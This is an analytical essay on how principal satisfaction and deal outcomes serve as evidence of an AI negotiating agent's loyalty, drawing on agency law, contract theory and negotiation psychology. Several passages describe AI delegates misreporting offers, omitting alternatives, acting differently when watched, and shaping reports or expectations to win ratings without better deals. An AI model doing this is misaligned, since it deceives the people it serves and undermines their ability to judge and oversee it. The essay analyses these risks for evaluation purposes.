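# Principal satisfaction and objective outcomes as evidence of an AI delegate's fidelity

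## Delegates, deals and the two ways of judging them

Principal satisfaction and objective outcomes are two kinds of evidence about how well a negotiator (the *delegate*) has served the person it negotiates for (the *principal*). The delegate may be a lawyer or an estate agent but is increasingly an AI system. Principal satisfaction is the principal's rating of the deal, the delegate or the service. An *objective outcome* is the terms she got, which someone else scores against what she said she wanted. Researchers would like both to show whether the delegate was loyal and careful, but the two often disagree and neither measures loyalty directly.

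The relationship is much older than AI. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of American law on the subject, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the other consents. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a test of how well AI agents represent their users, starts by comparing such agents to attorneys, real-estate agents and financial advisers. Companies already sell AI agents that do this kind of work. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) mentions Pine AI (Li's employer), whose agent negotiates bills and cancels subscriptions by phone, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses about prices and availability.

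### What the principal sees

In Li and Shi's account, a delegate holds two conversations. In one, the principal briefs the delegate, sends follow-up messages and receives results. In the other, the delegate talks to the *counterparty*, the person or agent on the opposite side, who never sees the briefing. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) builds this split into its experiments on AI negotiators. Users can read the private channel with their own agent but not the channel between the agents. They can approve or refuse the final deal, but for everything that led up to it they depend on the *report*, the delegate's account of what happened and what the two sides agreed.

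Pan and colleagues class an agent's message to its user as misreporting if it contradicts the record of the negotiation or omits an important alternative. In their example, an agent tells its user that the counterparty is offering $52 when the real offer is $48. A seller would probably notice the false figure when the money arrived. An omitted alternative is harder to catch because the rest of the sale may never reveal it.

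A product could show her the whole transcript, but she still would not know the highest price the buyer was willing to pay, since buyers have good reason to keep that to themselves.

### The terms used to describe a deal

A party's *reservation value* is the worst terms it would accept rather than walk away. Rowe's MIT teaching note, *More Terms in Negotiation*, describes it as the point at which the party's best available alternative becomes preferable to continuing the negotiation. A seller with a standing offer of $40 from a neighbour has no reason to take $38 from a stranger.

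The *target* is what a party hopes for before the negotiation starts. Culture at Work's introduction to negotiation terms gives the example of a second-hand textbook sale in which the buyer's target is $60 and the seller's is $90. They can't both reach their targets, but they may still make a deal, because only their reservation values determine whether one is possible.

The set of terms between the two reservation values is the *bargaining range*, which negotiation teachers also call the zone of possible agreement. Rowe notes that it can be negative. If the seller wants at least $50 and the buyer will pay at most $45, they can't settle until one of them changes their limit.

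*Surplus share* is the part of the value in the bargaining range that went to the principal. Microsoft uses this measure under the name "outcome optimality". It runs from 0, for the outcome in the range that most favours the counterparty, to 1, for the outcome that most favours the principal. For a seller with reservation value *r*, facing a buyer who would pay at most *b*, a sale at price *P* gives

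surplus share = (*P* − *r*) / (*b* − *r*).

If the principal is the buyer, the top line becomes *b* − *P*.

The formula requires both sides' limits, and hardly anyone knows both outside an experiment. Harvard's Program on Negotiation advises negotiators to estimate the counterpart's reservation point, and even a skilled delegate can usually do no better than an estimate. Microsoft's researchers could compute exact shares because they had set both limits themselves.

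The principal's own limit can be unclear too. In a used-car example from Li and Shi, the seller's briefing gives an asking price of $15,000, a minimum of $12,000 and a walk-away point below $11,500. Either of the last two figures could be her reservation value. If the buyer would have paid up to $15,000 and the car sells for $13,000, the seller's share of the surplus is 0.33 with a reservation value of $12,000 and 0.43 with one of $11,500.

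Researchers also disagree about where the top of the scale should be. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), a benchmark of AI negotiators acting for consumers, gives a score of 1 to the best result a faithful agent could reach in the scenario. That result can fall short of the counterparty's absolute limit, so a score of 0.6 on Liu's scale and on Microsoft's may not mean equally good deals.

An objective outcome can be something other than a price. Some of Microsoft's tasks concern the time of a meeting, and the researchers give every free slot a value between 0 and 1 according to the user's preferences. Such a score is objective in that someone other than the principal assigns it, but it is still based on the preferences she stated. If she cares whether the buyer will ride her bicycle but forgot to say so, the score won't reflect that, though her own rating may.

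Any mention of a principal's *satisfaction* should specify whether it is with the deal, the delegate or the report, because she can be satisfied with one and not another. She might be disappointed by the price but believe the delegate tried hard against a stubborn buyer, and find the report clear and frank. Her answer to a survey item such as "How satisfied were you with the service?" could reflect any of the three. Psychologists who study people negotiating for themselves use the Subjective Value Inventory, which has separate questions about the terms, oneself, the process and the relationship.

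### A bicycle sale

Suppose a principal wants to sell a bicycle. She would accept $40 and hopes for $60. She tells her delegate both numbers, and it later reports selling the bicycle for $65.

Whether the delegate negotiated well depends on the most the buyer would have paid. If his limit was $100, the bargaining range was $60 wide and her $25 gain was a surplus share of about 0.42. If his limit was $70, the range was $30 wide and the same gain was a share of about 0.83. With the $100 limit, a second delegate might have got a price of $85, which would have given her a share of 0.75.

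| Delegate | Buyer's limit | Price | Her gain over $40 | Surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 | $65 | $25 of $60 | 0.42 |
| First | $70 | $65 | $25 of $30 | 0.83 |
| Second | $100 | $85 | $45 of $60 | 0.75 |

With the first delegate, she gets $65 from either buyer. That is $5 more than she hoped for, and she is equally pleased both times. She makes no mistake about anything she could have known, since $65 does beat her target. But she doesn't know the buyer's limit, and she never sees the $85 the second delegate would have gotten, because she sells the bicycle only once.

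The table also shows that a higher surplus share can go with less money for the principal. The second delegate's share of 0.75 is lower than the 0.83 that the first delegate reached with the poorer buyer, yet the second delegate got the principal $20 more. Surplus share measures how a delegate divided what was available with a particular buyer. It doesn't reflect the delegate's success in finding a buyer who would pay more, which may matter much more to a seller who can choose among buyers.

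### Fidelity, capability and luck

*Fidelity* is how far the delegate pursues the principal's interests within the authority she gave it. Legal duties are a useful guide to what this includes. Under the American Law Institute's text, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with the relationship, stay within its actual authority, and comply with her lawful instructions. Liu draws five checkable duties from the same body of law: loyalty, obedience to actual authority, confidentiality, candor and diligence. He points out that the usual scores in negotiation benchmarks, how often the agent closes a deal and how much surplus it wins, measure none of them. If a delegate got $85 for the bicycle by promising to deliver it to the buyer's door, which the principal never authorised, it would have overstepped its authority despite the excellent price.

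*Capability* is how good a result the delegate can get when it tries. *Luck* is whatever the delegate doesn't control, such as which buyer turns up and how well he bluffs.

All of these affect the price, and the price alone won't separate them. In the sale at $65 to the buyer who would have paid $100, the delegate might have taken the first decent offer to close quickly, because it belongs to a platform that earns a fee on every completed sale. It might have tried to get the best price for the principal but haggled badly. Or it might have bargained well against an unusually convincing bluffer. The principal's satisfaction and the surplus share are the same in all three cases. Good results have the same problem. If the buyer with the $70 limit happens to open at $65, a delegate that accepts immediately gets a surplus share of 0.83 without any bargaining.

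Economists have long studied a version of this problem, which they call the principal-agent problem. An employer often can't observe what an employee does and has only an imperfect measure of performance. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), on that year's economics prize for contract theory, gives the case of a manager whose pay depends on the firm's share price. Such pay rewards her for good luck and punishes her for bad luck, since share prices also move for reasons outside her control. Basing her pay on how her firm does relative to similar firms works better. For the bicycle, this would mean comparing the delegate's deal with what other delegates got from the same buyer or similar buyers. A researcher can arrange that comparison fairly easily, but a person with one bicycle can't.

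Microsoft scores the process as well as the result. Its "due diligence" score compares each step the agent took with the step a competent advocate would have taken. Such an advocate gathers the relevant information, opens with a position that favours the principal, and concedes only after better options have run out. Microsoft then sorts each case by both scores. The agent is robust if both are good and negligent if both are poor. A good result from a careless process counts as lucky, and a poor result from a careful one counts as ineffective, which Microsoft reads as a gap in capability rather than negligence.

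This helps separate fidelity from luck. It does less to separate fidelity from capability, because a delegate can skip steps out of indifference to the principal or because it doesn't know they matter, and both lower the score. A delegate working for somebody else could also carry out every step carefully and hold back only at the last offer. Inferring what a delegate was trying to do takes more than one bargain, and probably requires tests that vary its incentives while keeping the task the same.

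A principal may not notice that a delegate has served her poorly. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a shopping agent whose operator has told it to prefer certain sellers, even when others charge less. The user gets her item within the constraints she set and sees no harm, so she would very likely report in a survey that she was satisfied. But she has lost a benefit that a loyal agent would have secured, and agency law treats that loss as a harm.

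A principal's opinion of her delegate combines several judgements. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in a model of trust between people in organisations, separate the other party's ability from its benevolence (whether it wants to do good to the person relying on it) and its integrity (whether it holds to principles that person accepts). They argue that each can vary independently. A single rating of "trust in my agent" therefore doesn't show whether she thinks it skilled, well-meaning or honest, and she could be right about one of these and wrong about another.

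Under the American Law Institute's rules, a principal's consent can excuse conduct that would otherwise breach an agent's duty of loyalty, but only if the agent acted in good faith, dealt fairly with her and disclosed the material facts that would reasonably affect her judgment. The agent need not disclose facts she has said she already knows or does not want to know. A satisfaction rating isn't legal consent, but the same reasoning seems to apply. Her approval of the $65 is weaker evidence of good service if the delegate knew of an $80 offer and didn't tell her.

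### Recognition and the report

This raises two empirical questions. The first is whether principals can recognise poor service. *Recognition* here means being able to tell a worse-performing delegate from a better one, which is a stricter test than being able to say whether one is pleased. The bicycle seller in the example cannot do this, because she has one price and nothing to compare it with except her own hopes. Real principals may do better, since they may have sold a bicycle before, looked up what similar ones go for, or used more than one delegate. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees without asking them to approve any deal. Employees represented by the weaker model got worse deals and didn't seem to notice.

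The other question is whether the delegate's account can change the principal's rating while the deal stays the same. Suppose the delegate sells the bicycle for $65. It could report only the price. It could add that the buyer opened at $45 and that it held out until he came up by $20, or it could add that it suspects he would have gone higher. All of these reports might be true of the same negotiation, and the principal receives the same money whichever one she reads. If her rating differs between them, that difference comes from the report, and a researcher who has only the rating can't tell how much of it is due to the report.

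## What satisfaction and outcome scores can reveal in theory

Nobody can observe a delegate's fidelity directly, so an evaluator has to infer it from signals such as the principal's rating or the surplus share. How much a signal should change the evaluator's estimate depends on how often it appears with faithful delegates and how often it appears with unfaithful ones. Knowing that 80% of principals with faithful delegates are satisfied doesn't help on its own, because 80% of principals with unfaithful delegates may be satisfied too.

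### The likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is its probability with a faithful delegate divided by its probability with an unfaithful one. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture on incentive contracts, uses the same ratio to tell high effort from low. A value above 1 favours high effort and a value below 1 favours low effort. For fidelity, the evaluator multiplies:

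odds of fidelity afterwards = odds of fidelity beforehand × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the delegate was faithful divided by the probability that it wasn't, so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1.

The rates in this table are invented only to show the arithmetic. In every row the evaluator starts from a probability of 0.5.

| Observation | Rate with a faithful delegate | Rate with an unfaithful delegate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of fidelity afterwards |
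|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good surplus share | 70% | 30% | 2.33 | 0.70 |
| Satisfied principal | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| Satisfied principal, persuasive reports | 80% | 85% | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Dissatisfied principal, persuasive reports | 20% | 15% | 1.33 | 0.57 |

If a principal reports being satisfied, the evaluator's probability that the delegate is faithful rises only from 0.50 to 0.53, because most principals are satisfied whether or not the delegate is faithful. Such similar satisfaction rates are most plausible for credence goods, services whose quality the buyer can't judge even after receiving them. A good surplus share is more than twice as common with faithful delegates, so seeing one raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.70.

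In the bottom two rows, the deals are unchanged, but unfaithful delegates write persuasive reports and 85% of their principals are satisfied. The probability that a delegate is faithful now falls to 0.48 if its principal is satisfied and rises to 0.57 if the principal complains.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal good news about some quality if it becomes more probable as the quality rises, bad news if it becomes less probable, and neutral if its probability stays the same. He proves that a signal more favourable than another in this sense is more favourable for every starting belief that leaves some doubt. An evaluator whose belief starts at 0.9 instead of 0.5 would still count the satisfied answer as weak good news with ordinary reports, raising the belief to 0.91, and as bad news with persuasive ones, lowering it to 0.89.

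Ratings are easy to collect, and a company may have thousands of them. If they are independent of one another, seven satisfied answers in a row have a combined likelihood ratio of about 2.5, slightly higher than that of one good surplus share. Enough ratings can therefore provide strong evidence about whether a delegate is faithful, but only if the company knows the true satisfaction rates. Suppose it still believes that 70% of badly served principals are satisfied, when persuasive reports have raised the figure to 85%. It collects 100 ratings of an unfaithful delegate, and 85 are favourable. Using its mistaken figures, the company calculates odds of about 194 to 1 that the delegate is faithful. Further ratings would make it more confident in the wrong answer, unless somebody noticed that 85% is higher than the company expects even from a faithful delegate.

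In the bicycle sale, whether the principal's rating is informative depends on her target. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $100, a faithful delegate would get $85, and an unfaithful one would settle for $65. If the principal hopes for $60, either price satisfies her, so her satisfaction is not evidence of which delegate she has. If she hopes for $75, only the faithful delegate satisfies her, so her rating distinguishes the two perfectly. The delegates' surplus shares, 0.75 and 0.42, differ regardless of her target.

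A higher outcome score isn't always good news about fidelity either. Milgrom gives an example in which profit is the sum of effort, which ranges from 0 to 0.9, and luck, which is 0 or 1. A profit of 1.0 can only come from no effort and good luck, while a profit of 0.1 must come from some effort and bad luck. Similarly, if no delegate could sell the bicycle for $85 without promising a home delivery that the principal never authorised, a price of $85 would be worse news about fidelity than $65.

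### Whether a rating adds anything to the terms

Suppose the evaluator already has the terms of the deal and wonders whether to survey the principal as well. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, answered a question of this form about pay. An employer sees the output *x* but not the worker's action *a*, and could also base pay on some additional signal *y*. Holmström's answer, which economists call the *informativeness principle*, is that *y* is worth using if and only if it carries information about the action beyond what *x* already carries. It carries none when the probability *f* of seeing *x* and *y* together splits into two factors:

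*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*, *a*)

The action appears only in the factor *h*, which doesn't contain *y*, so once the employer knows *x*, learning *y* can't change her view of the action. Statisticians call *x* a sufficient statistic.

In his lecture, Holmström illustrates this with burglary insurance. He supposes that a householder's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much damage follows. The insurer can therefore learn about the precautions from whether a break-in happened, but the size of the loss adds no further information. The best policy then has a fixed deductible, and the insurer pays the rest.

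The bicycle seller's satisfaction rating may be as uninformative as the size of the burglary loss. If she sees only the price and compares it with her $60 target, an evaluator who knows both numbers can predict her rating. Her mood that day may make the prediction less accurate, but it isn't evidence about the delegate. Holmström was writing about contracts and hidden effort rather than surveys and loyalty. His condition on evidence still seems to apply, since it concerns what anyone could infer.

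Her rating does add evidence when it reflects preferences the scorer doesn't know about. Suppose she told the delegate that she wanted the bicycle to go to someone who would ride it, but the scorer has only the price and the two limits. Among sales at $65 to buyers with the same limit, a faithful delegate finds a rider 60% of the time and an unfaithful one 30% of the time (these rates are also invented). If she is satisfied exactly when the buyer is a rider, her satisfaction has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of fidelity, even though all these sales have the same score.

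It matters that she told the delegate she wanted a rider to have the bicycle. If she hadn't, a faithful delegate would have had no more reason than an unfaithful one to look for a rider, so her disappointment at a buyer who wants the bicycle for parts would hardly count against the delegate. At most, it might suggest that the delegate should have asked. She may also have seen conduct that the terms don't record, such as a delegate that ignored her messages or a buyer who turned up expecting a delivery she never agreed to.

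Holmström shows that even a very noisy signal has some positive value if it is informative and costs nothing to collect and use. A rating that moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.53 therefore qualifies, at least while the rates behind it hold. He also notes that this result doesn't show how valuable a signal is, and that the value can be negligible.

A signal can also help by showing how lucky the delegate was. Holmström describes a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. Some breakdowns come from a component he can't control. If the employer can find out which component failed, she should pay him more when it wasn't one of his. In the bicycle sale, the buyer's limit gives similar information about luck. The limit alone is no evidence about the delegate, but it makes the price much easier to interpret. This is the main argument for scoring surplus shares instead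 of raw prices.

Full information about a negotiation is expensive, and Holmström shows that an employer can save money by looking only sometimes, because a signal collected at random or only after a bad result is still informative. A platform could read the complete record of one sale in twenty. Reading only the sales that draw complaints would work less well if persuasive reports were swaying principals. With equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful delegates and the rates in the table, 57% of the complaints would be about the faithful ones.

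*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes the principle as widely believed to be the most robust result in its field, but the principle's original proof needs technical assumptions. Holmström replaced the requirement that the agent choose his best action with the weaker condition that no small change in effort would benefit him. He also had to assume that the agent has a single best choice, and left open whether this holds in general. These difficulties concern the design of pay, so an evaluator who only wants to know whether the delegate was faithful can rely on the principle's statistical part.

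### What happens when someone rewards the score

The 80% and 70% rates are for delegates that gain nothing from a high rating. The rates would probably change if delegates were rewarded for their ratings. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. In the main version of the model, the agent's cost depends only on the total attention he gives, and his pay rises linearly with each measured result. Raising the reward for one task therefore draws his attention away from the others.

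Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is paying teachers based on pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Similarly, a factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces but lower quality or worn-out machines. They find that the case for rewarding any one activity weakens as the activities competing with it become harder to measure. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, even when one task can be measured well.

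Suppose the delegate selling the bicycle has ten units of effort to divide between bargaining and writing its report. Without bargaining it gets $65, and each unit of bargaining adds $2 to the price. The principal rates the delegate out of 100, and her rating rises by one point for each unit of bargaining and by three for each unit spent on the report. A delegate rewarded for high prices puts all ten units into bargaining, which raises the price to $85 and her rating by 10 points. A delegate rewarded for high ratings puts all ten into the report, which raises her rating by 30 points but leaves the price at $65, so she is more satisfied with a sale that earns her $20 less.

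Rewarding the surplus share is better for her here, but only because the example includes only price and rating. A delegate rewarded for the price alone has reason to neglect to report candidly, to ignore her wish for a buyer who rides, and to promise the delivery she never authorised. An AI delegate earns no wage, but a developer who trains it on users' ratings or deal scores creates much the same incentive, as does a company that keeps whichever model scores best.

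The two theories are compatible, although the informativeness principle favours using every informative signal and the multitask model sometimes favours leaving one out. The 1979 model has only one kind of effort, so a reward can't shift effort towards the wrong task. An evaluator can also consult a rating without rewarding delegates for it, as long as the rating doesn't influence which delegates stay in use.

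Besides weaker rewards, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer can restrict competing activities or divide the work. For a delegate, the restriction might mean requiring the principal's approval before the delegate promises anything beyond the price. In their model, the best division gives the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another. For example, one system could bargain for the best price, and a separate one with no stake in the rating could write the report from the record of the negotiation.

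### When the listener distrusts silence

Economists have a fairly optimistic theory about reports from interested parties. In Milgrom's model of a sales encounter, a salesman on commission can withhold facts about his product but can't misstate them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. The buyer knows what the salesman wants and treats any missing fact as unfavourable. If the salesman reports that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, she may infer that it doesn't exceed it by much. Milgrom shows that in equilibrium the salesman discloses everything relevant to her decision. He credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument in a 1980 working paper.

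The argument follows a series of steps that economists call *unraveling*. Suppose the delegate sells the bicycle for $65 and has a record of the best offer it received. The principal knows that the record exists and that the best offer was $65, $70, $75 or $80, each equally likely. The delegate wants her to think it passed up as little money as possible.

If every delegate kept quiet, the principal would estimate the loss at the average, $7.50. A delegate that had passed up nothing, or only $5, would therefore do better to show her the record. Silence would then mean a loss of $10 or $15, with an average of $12.50, so a delegate that had passed up $10 would show the record too. Only the delegate that had turned down $80 would have nothing to gain by disclosing, and she could infer its $15 loss from its silence. She would learn the truth in all four cases without a rule requiring disclosure.

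This outcome requires the delegate's claims to be verifiable and the principal to understand the delegate's motive. Milgrom emphasises that the buyer must also be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Checking each reported fact isn't enough if the buyer can't tell whether there are others.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* deals with listeners who are unsure what the speaker knows, and it finds that unraveling then breaks down.

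Suppose that half of all delegates keep no record of rival offers, that their losses follow the same pattern as everyone else's, and that the principal can't tell a delegate without a record from one that is hiding it. Delegates that passed up nothing or $5 still show their records. The silent delegates are those without a record, whose average loss is $7.50, and those hiding a loss of $10 or $15. Averaging over both groups, she estimates a silent delegate's loss at about $9.17. That is less than $10, so the delegate that passed up $10 has no reason to show its record, and the one that turned down $80 looks much better than it was.

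This principal at least knows that a record might exist. A principal who has never thought about rival offers won't wonder why the report doesn't mention any, so she can't discipline the delegate by drawing conclusions from its silence. Many people who use a delegate for an unfamiliar kind of deal are probably in this position.

Limited attention also weakens disclosure. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only *k* facts when the salesman has more. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the *k* most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of these. If the seller of the bicycle reads only three lines about a long negotiation, the delegate may truthfully report that the buyer opened at $45, came up by $20 and paid the same day. A sceptical seller would discount these facts properly but still miss the omitted details, while a trusting one would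 think too highly of the sale.

Even full disclosure covers only what the delegate found out. Escudé (2023) models a sender who gathers information covertly and has limited scope to misreport it. In equilibrium, the receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered, but the sender chooses what to investigate. If a delegate never contacts a second buyer, its report can be honest and complete yet omit any better offer that buyer would have made.

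### Persuading a listener who knows the rule

A speaker who chooses what information to produce can sway even a fully rational listener. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the full result, and the judge knows which investigation he chose.

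With no investigation the judge always acquits, and with a perfect one she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates the 30 who are guilty and 30 who aren't. An incriminated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts all 60, even though she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

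The prosecutor can't make the judge's beliefs wrong on average. The judge's belief in guilt is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, which averages to the original 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that rationality imposes no other constraint, so a speaker can produce any distribution of beliefs that averages to the starting one.

Now suppose that 40 of every 100 bicycle sales are good and 60 are poor, and that each principal approves her delegate's work if a good sale is at least as likely as a poor one. The delegate's maker fixes and publishes a rule under which the delegate describes all 40 good sales and 40 of the poor ones as strong, and the other 20 as weak. A principal who reads "strong" knows the sale is equally likely to be good or poor, so she approves. Approval is 80%, compared with 40% if reports fully revealed each sale's quality, even though the sales are the same.

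The reports don't help her judge the sales, either. Without them, she would approve no sales and be right about the 60 poor ones. With them, she is right about 40 of the 80 sales she approves and all 20 she rejects, also 60 in total.

This kind of persuasion depends on her making a yes-or-no choice. If she instead rated the sale from 0 to 100, giving the percent chance she thought it was good, her ratings would average 40 under any reporting rule she understood. An experimenter could therefore change only the report and check whether the average rises. If it does, principals aren't allowing for the rule behind the report, or their ratings reflect something besides their belief about the deal, such as how much they enjoyed reading the report.

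Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the speaker commits to the rule beforehand and can't distort the result afterwards. They compare this to a school that fixes a coarse grading policy, or a clinical trial whose design researchers must register in advance. A reporting template that a company applies to every sale might count as such a commitment, if principals knew the template. Without commitment, the delegate would be tempted to call all 100 sales strong, and a principal who understood this would ignore the word.

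Their model limits what a speaker can gain from rational listeners, since no other form of communication they consider gives him more. That limit doesn't apply to a principal who takes reports at face value. If she approves whenever she reads "strong", a delegate that calls every sale strong gets her approval all 100 times.

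## Laboratory studies of people who negotiate for themselves

For decades, psychologists have studied people who bargain for themselves, usually by asking business students to act out a sale and then comparing their satisfaction with their results. The two are only weakly correlated. These negotiators hear every offer themselves and don't rely on a delegate's report, so the gap must come from their own judgement and from what they can't know about the other side. A principal who was absent from the bargaining has even less information for judging the deal.

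### How researchers measure subjective value

In *What do people value when they negotiate*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) developed the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire that negotiation researchers still use. They define subjective value as the "social, perceptual, and emotional consequences of a negotiation". Their working paper of the same title reports the four studies behind the inventory in full. The published article's abstract describes the same four studies, 20 categories and four groups, but the working paper's definition of subjective value lacks the word "perceptual".

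In the first study, 103 people recalled one personal and one business negotiation from the past year. They were MIT undergraduates, members of the public from the Boston area, and people who negotiate for unions or management. They listed everything that had mattered to them in each negotiation and rated each item's importance from 1 to 7.

Four coders sorted the answers into 20 categories. Two covered the terms of the deal, one for terms with a number, such as price, and one for terms without, such as quality. The other 18 were legitimacy, impact on outsiders, respect, fairness, a good attitude, positive emotion, an effective process, morality, resolution, relationship quality, trust, listening, satisfaction, acknowledgement of wrongdoing, saving face, compromise, winning, and a peaceful process.

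Terms made up about 47% of what people listed, far more than any other subject, yet half of the participants didn't mention them. Those who did rated terms no more important than the other things on their lists (5.38 against 5.31 for business negotiations). Curhan and colleagues conclude that researchers may badly underrate the subjective side. That may be right, but people rated only what they had chosen to list, so a category that few people care about can still score very highly. Morality, for example, averaged 6.7 in business negotiations but made up about 1% of the answers. The researchers also defined negotiation broadly enough to include a talk with one's father, where people presumably care more about being heard than they do when selling a bicycle.

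In the second study, the researchers wrote two examples of each category on cards and gave the 40 cards to 15 members of Harvard's Program on Negotiation, including professors, mediation trainers and consultants. Each specialist sorted the cards into as many piles as they thought sensible, seven on average. The researchers counted how often the specialists put each pair of cards in different piles. A cluster analysis, which groups cards that people tended to put together, produced four groups: feelings about the terms, the self, the process and the relationship. The last two also formed a larger group, which the researchers call rapport. The self group is rather mixed, since it contains saving face and doing the right thing but also liking the outcome and treating third parties well.

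In the third study, the researchers drafted 66 questions and tried them on 141 business students at Berkeley. They kept the best four questions in each of four groups and gave these 16 to another 272 students at UCLA. Half of those students answered about a classroom salary negotiation and half about a real one. A model that treated the groups of questions as separate fitted the answers better than a model with a single overall feeling, but the groups still overlapped a lot. Feelings about the terms had a correlation of 0.72 with feelings about the relationship and 0.70 with feelings about the process, so someone who likes the other party will tend to report liking the deal too.

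### How closely the ratings follow the results

The fourth study compared questionnaire responses with negotiation results. At MIT, 104 master's students negotiated in pairs over the transfer of recycling equipment between two firms. On some issues one side's gain was the other's loss, on some both sides wanted the same thing, and on others both could do better by trading concessions. The researchers scored every agreement in points and compared each student only with others in the same role.

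| Feelings about | One of the four questions | Correlation with points scored |
|---|---|---|
| The terms | How satisfied are you with your own outcome? | 0.25 |
| The self | Did you behave according to your own principles and values? | −0.06 |
| The process | Did your counterpart listen to your concerns? | 0.16 |
| The relationship | Did the negotiation make you trust your counterpart? | 0.05 |
| All of these | All 16 questions | 0.12 |

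Only the correlation between results and feelings about the terms differs reliably from zero, and it is small. If both follow a bell curve and we pick two students in the same role at random, the one with the better result will feel better about the terms 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because the sample was small, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.06 and 0.42.

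These figures allow a rough check on the invented rates used earlier to illustrate the likelihood ratio. Suppose again that 70% of faithful delegates and 30% of unfaithful ones get a good result, meaning one above the median. If principals' feelings about the terms followed results as loosely as these students' did, 53% of principals with faithful delegates would feel better about the terms than the median principal, against 47% of those with unfaithful ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.14, the same as for the invented satisfaction rates of 80% and 70%. This calculation assumes that the delegate affects a principal's feelings only through the result, and not through its report or any conduct she notices.

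The students' feelings about the terms correlated much more strongly, at 0.76, with whether the deal had gone better than they expected. Some of this correlation is probably an artefact, since the students answered both questions at the same sitting and a cheerful student would rate both highly. Still, the difference between 0.25 and 0.76 is large, and it suggests that people judge a deal mainly by comparing it with something they had in mind.

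If a company averaged all 16 answers into one satisfaction score, that score would have a correlation of 0.12 with results, about half the correlation for the four questions about the terms. The other 12 questions mostly add noise for someone who wants evidence about the deal.

### Targets and reservation values

A seller can compare a price with her reservation price or with her target. In *Disconnecting Negotiated Outcomes and Evaluations*, Galinsky, Medvec and Mussweiler (2002) found that negotiators who focused on their target got better deals than those who focused on a lower bound, such as their reservation price, but were less satisfied with them. Curhan and colleagues cite this work and Thompson's *The impact of minimum goals and aspirations on judgments of success in negotiations* (1995) as evidence that raising people's aspirations, or drawing attention to them, can improve their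 results while making them less happy.

Suppose two people are each selling a bicycle. Each would accept as little as $40, and each faces a buyer who would pay up to $100. The first seller focuses on her $40 minimum, settles for $55, and is pleased to get $15 more than that. The second focuses on an $80 target, settles for $70, and is disappointed to fall $10 short. Each judges her price correctly against the figure she had in mind, but an evaluator who ranked the deals by satisfaction would rank the $55 sale above the $70 one.

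In the last experiment by Galinsky and colleagues, negotiators were reminded of their lower bound after the bargaining had ended. This raised the satisfaction of those who had focused on their targets, so that satisfaction agreed with results. A reminder can't improve a finished deal, so this is direct evidence that a change of reference point alone can change a rating. A delegate could exploit the same effect in its report. However, the reminder also made the ratings more informative. A survey might therefore work better if each principal first recalled the worst terms she would have accepted, so that they all used the same kind of reference point.

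Expectations can also change before bargaining starts. *What makes negotiators happy* (Novemsky and Schweitzer, 2004) describes mediation studies by Conlon and Ross in which people who set lower expectations were more satisfied with their outcomes. A delegate that lowered its principal's expectations during the briefing would probably get better ratings, whether or not it got better deals. Sometimes it should lower them, as when a principal hopes to sell her bicycle for $150 and similar ones sell for $70. But her rating wouldn't show whether the delegate was advising her candidly or just saying what suited it.

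People seem to use several reference points at once. In experiments reported in *The Influence of the Tri-reference Points on Fairness and Satisfaction Perception*, participants judged salaries against a minimum requirement, the status quo and a goal. In one experiment, average satisfaction was 2.13 for a salary below the minimum, 3.55 between the minimum and the status quo, 4.96 between the status quo and the goal, and 6.13 above the goal. Participants may also have been more satisfied because they were getting more money, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the reference points. The same participants cared much less about what somebody else earned, and earning less than another person lowered average satisfaction only from 4.26 to 4.06.

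### A first offer accepted at once

Galinsky, Seiden, Kim and Medvec (2002), as recounted by Novemsky and Schweitzer, found that negotiators whose first offer was accepted at once were less satisfied than those who had to haggle, even when they had earned more. The effect appeared in both imagined scenarios and a simulated negotiation. Kray and Gelfand, in *Relief versus Regret*, attribute it to "upward counterfactual thoughts", thoughts about how things could have gone better. For example, a seller who asks $70 and hears an immediate "yes" will probably wonder whether she should have asked for more. Kray and Gelfand ran three further experiments on whether men and women react differently to immediate acceptance.

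Psychologists present this as a disconnect between satisfaction and results, but whether it is a mistake depends on how the result is measured. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $40. One buyer, with a limit of $100, accepts her price of $70 immediately, while another, with a limit of $70, haggles her down to $65. She earns $5 more from the first sale, but her share of the surplus is 0.50 in the first and 0.83 in the second. If she is happier with the second sale, her satisfaction is consistent with her surplus share but not with the money she earned.

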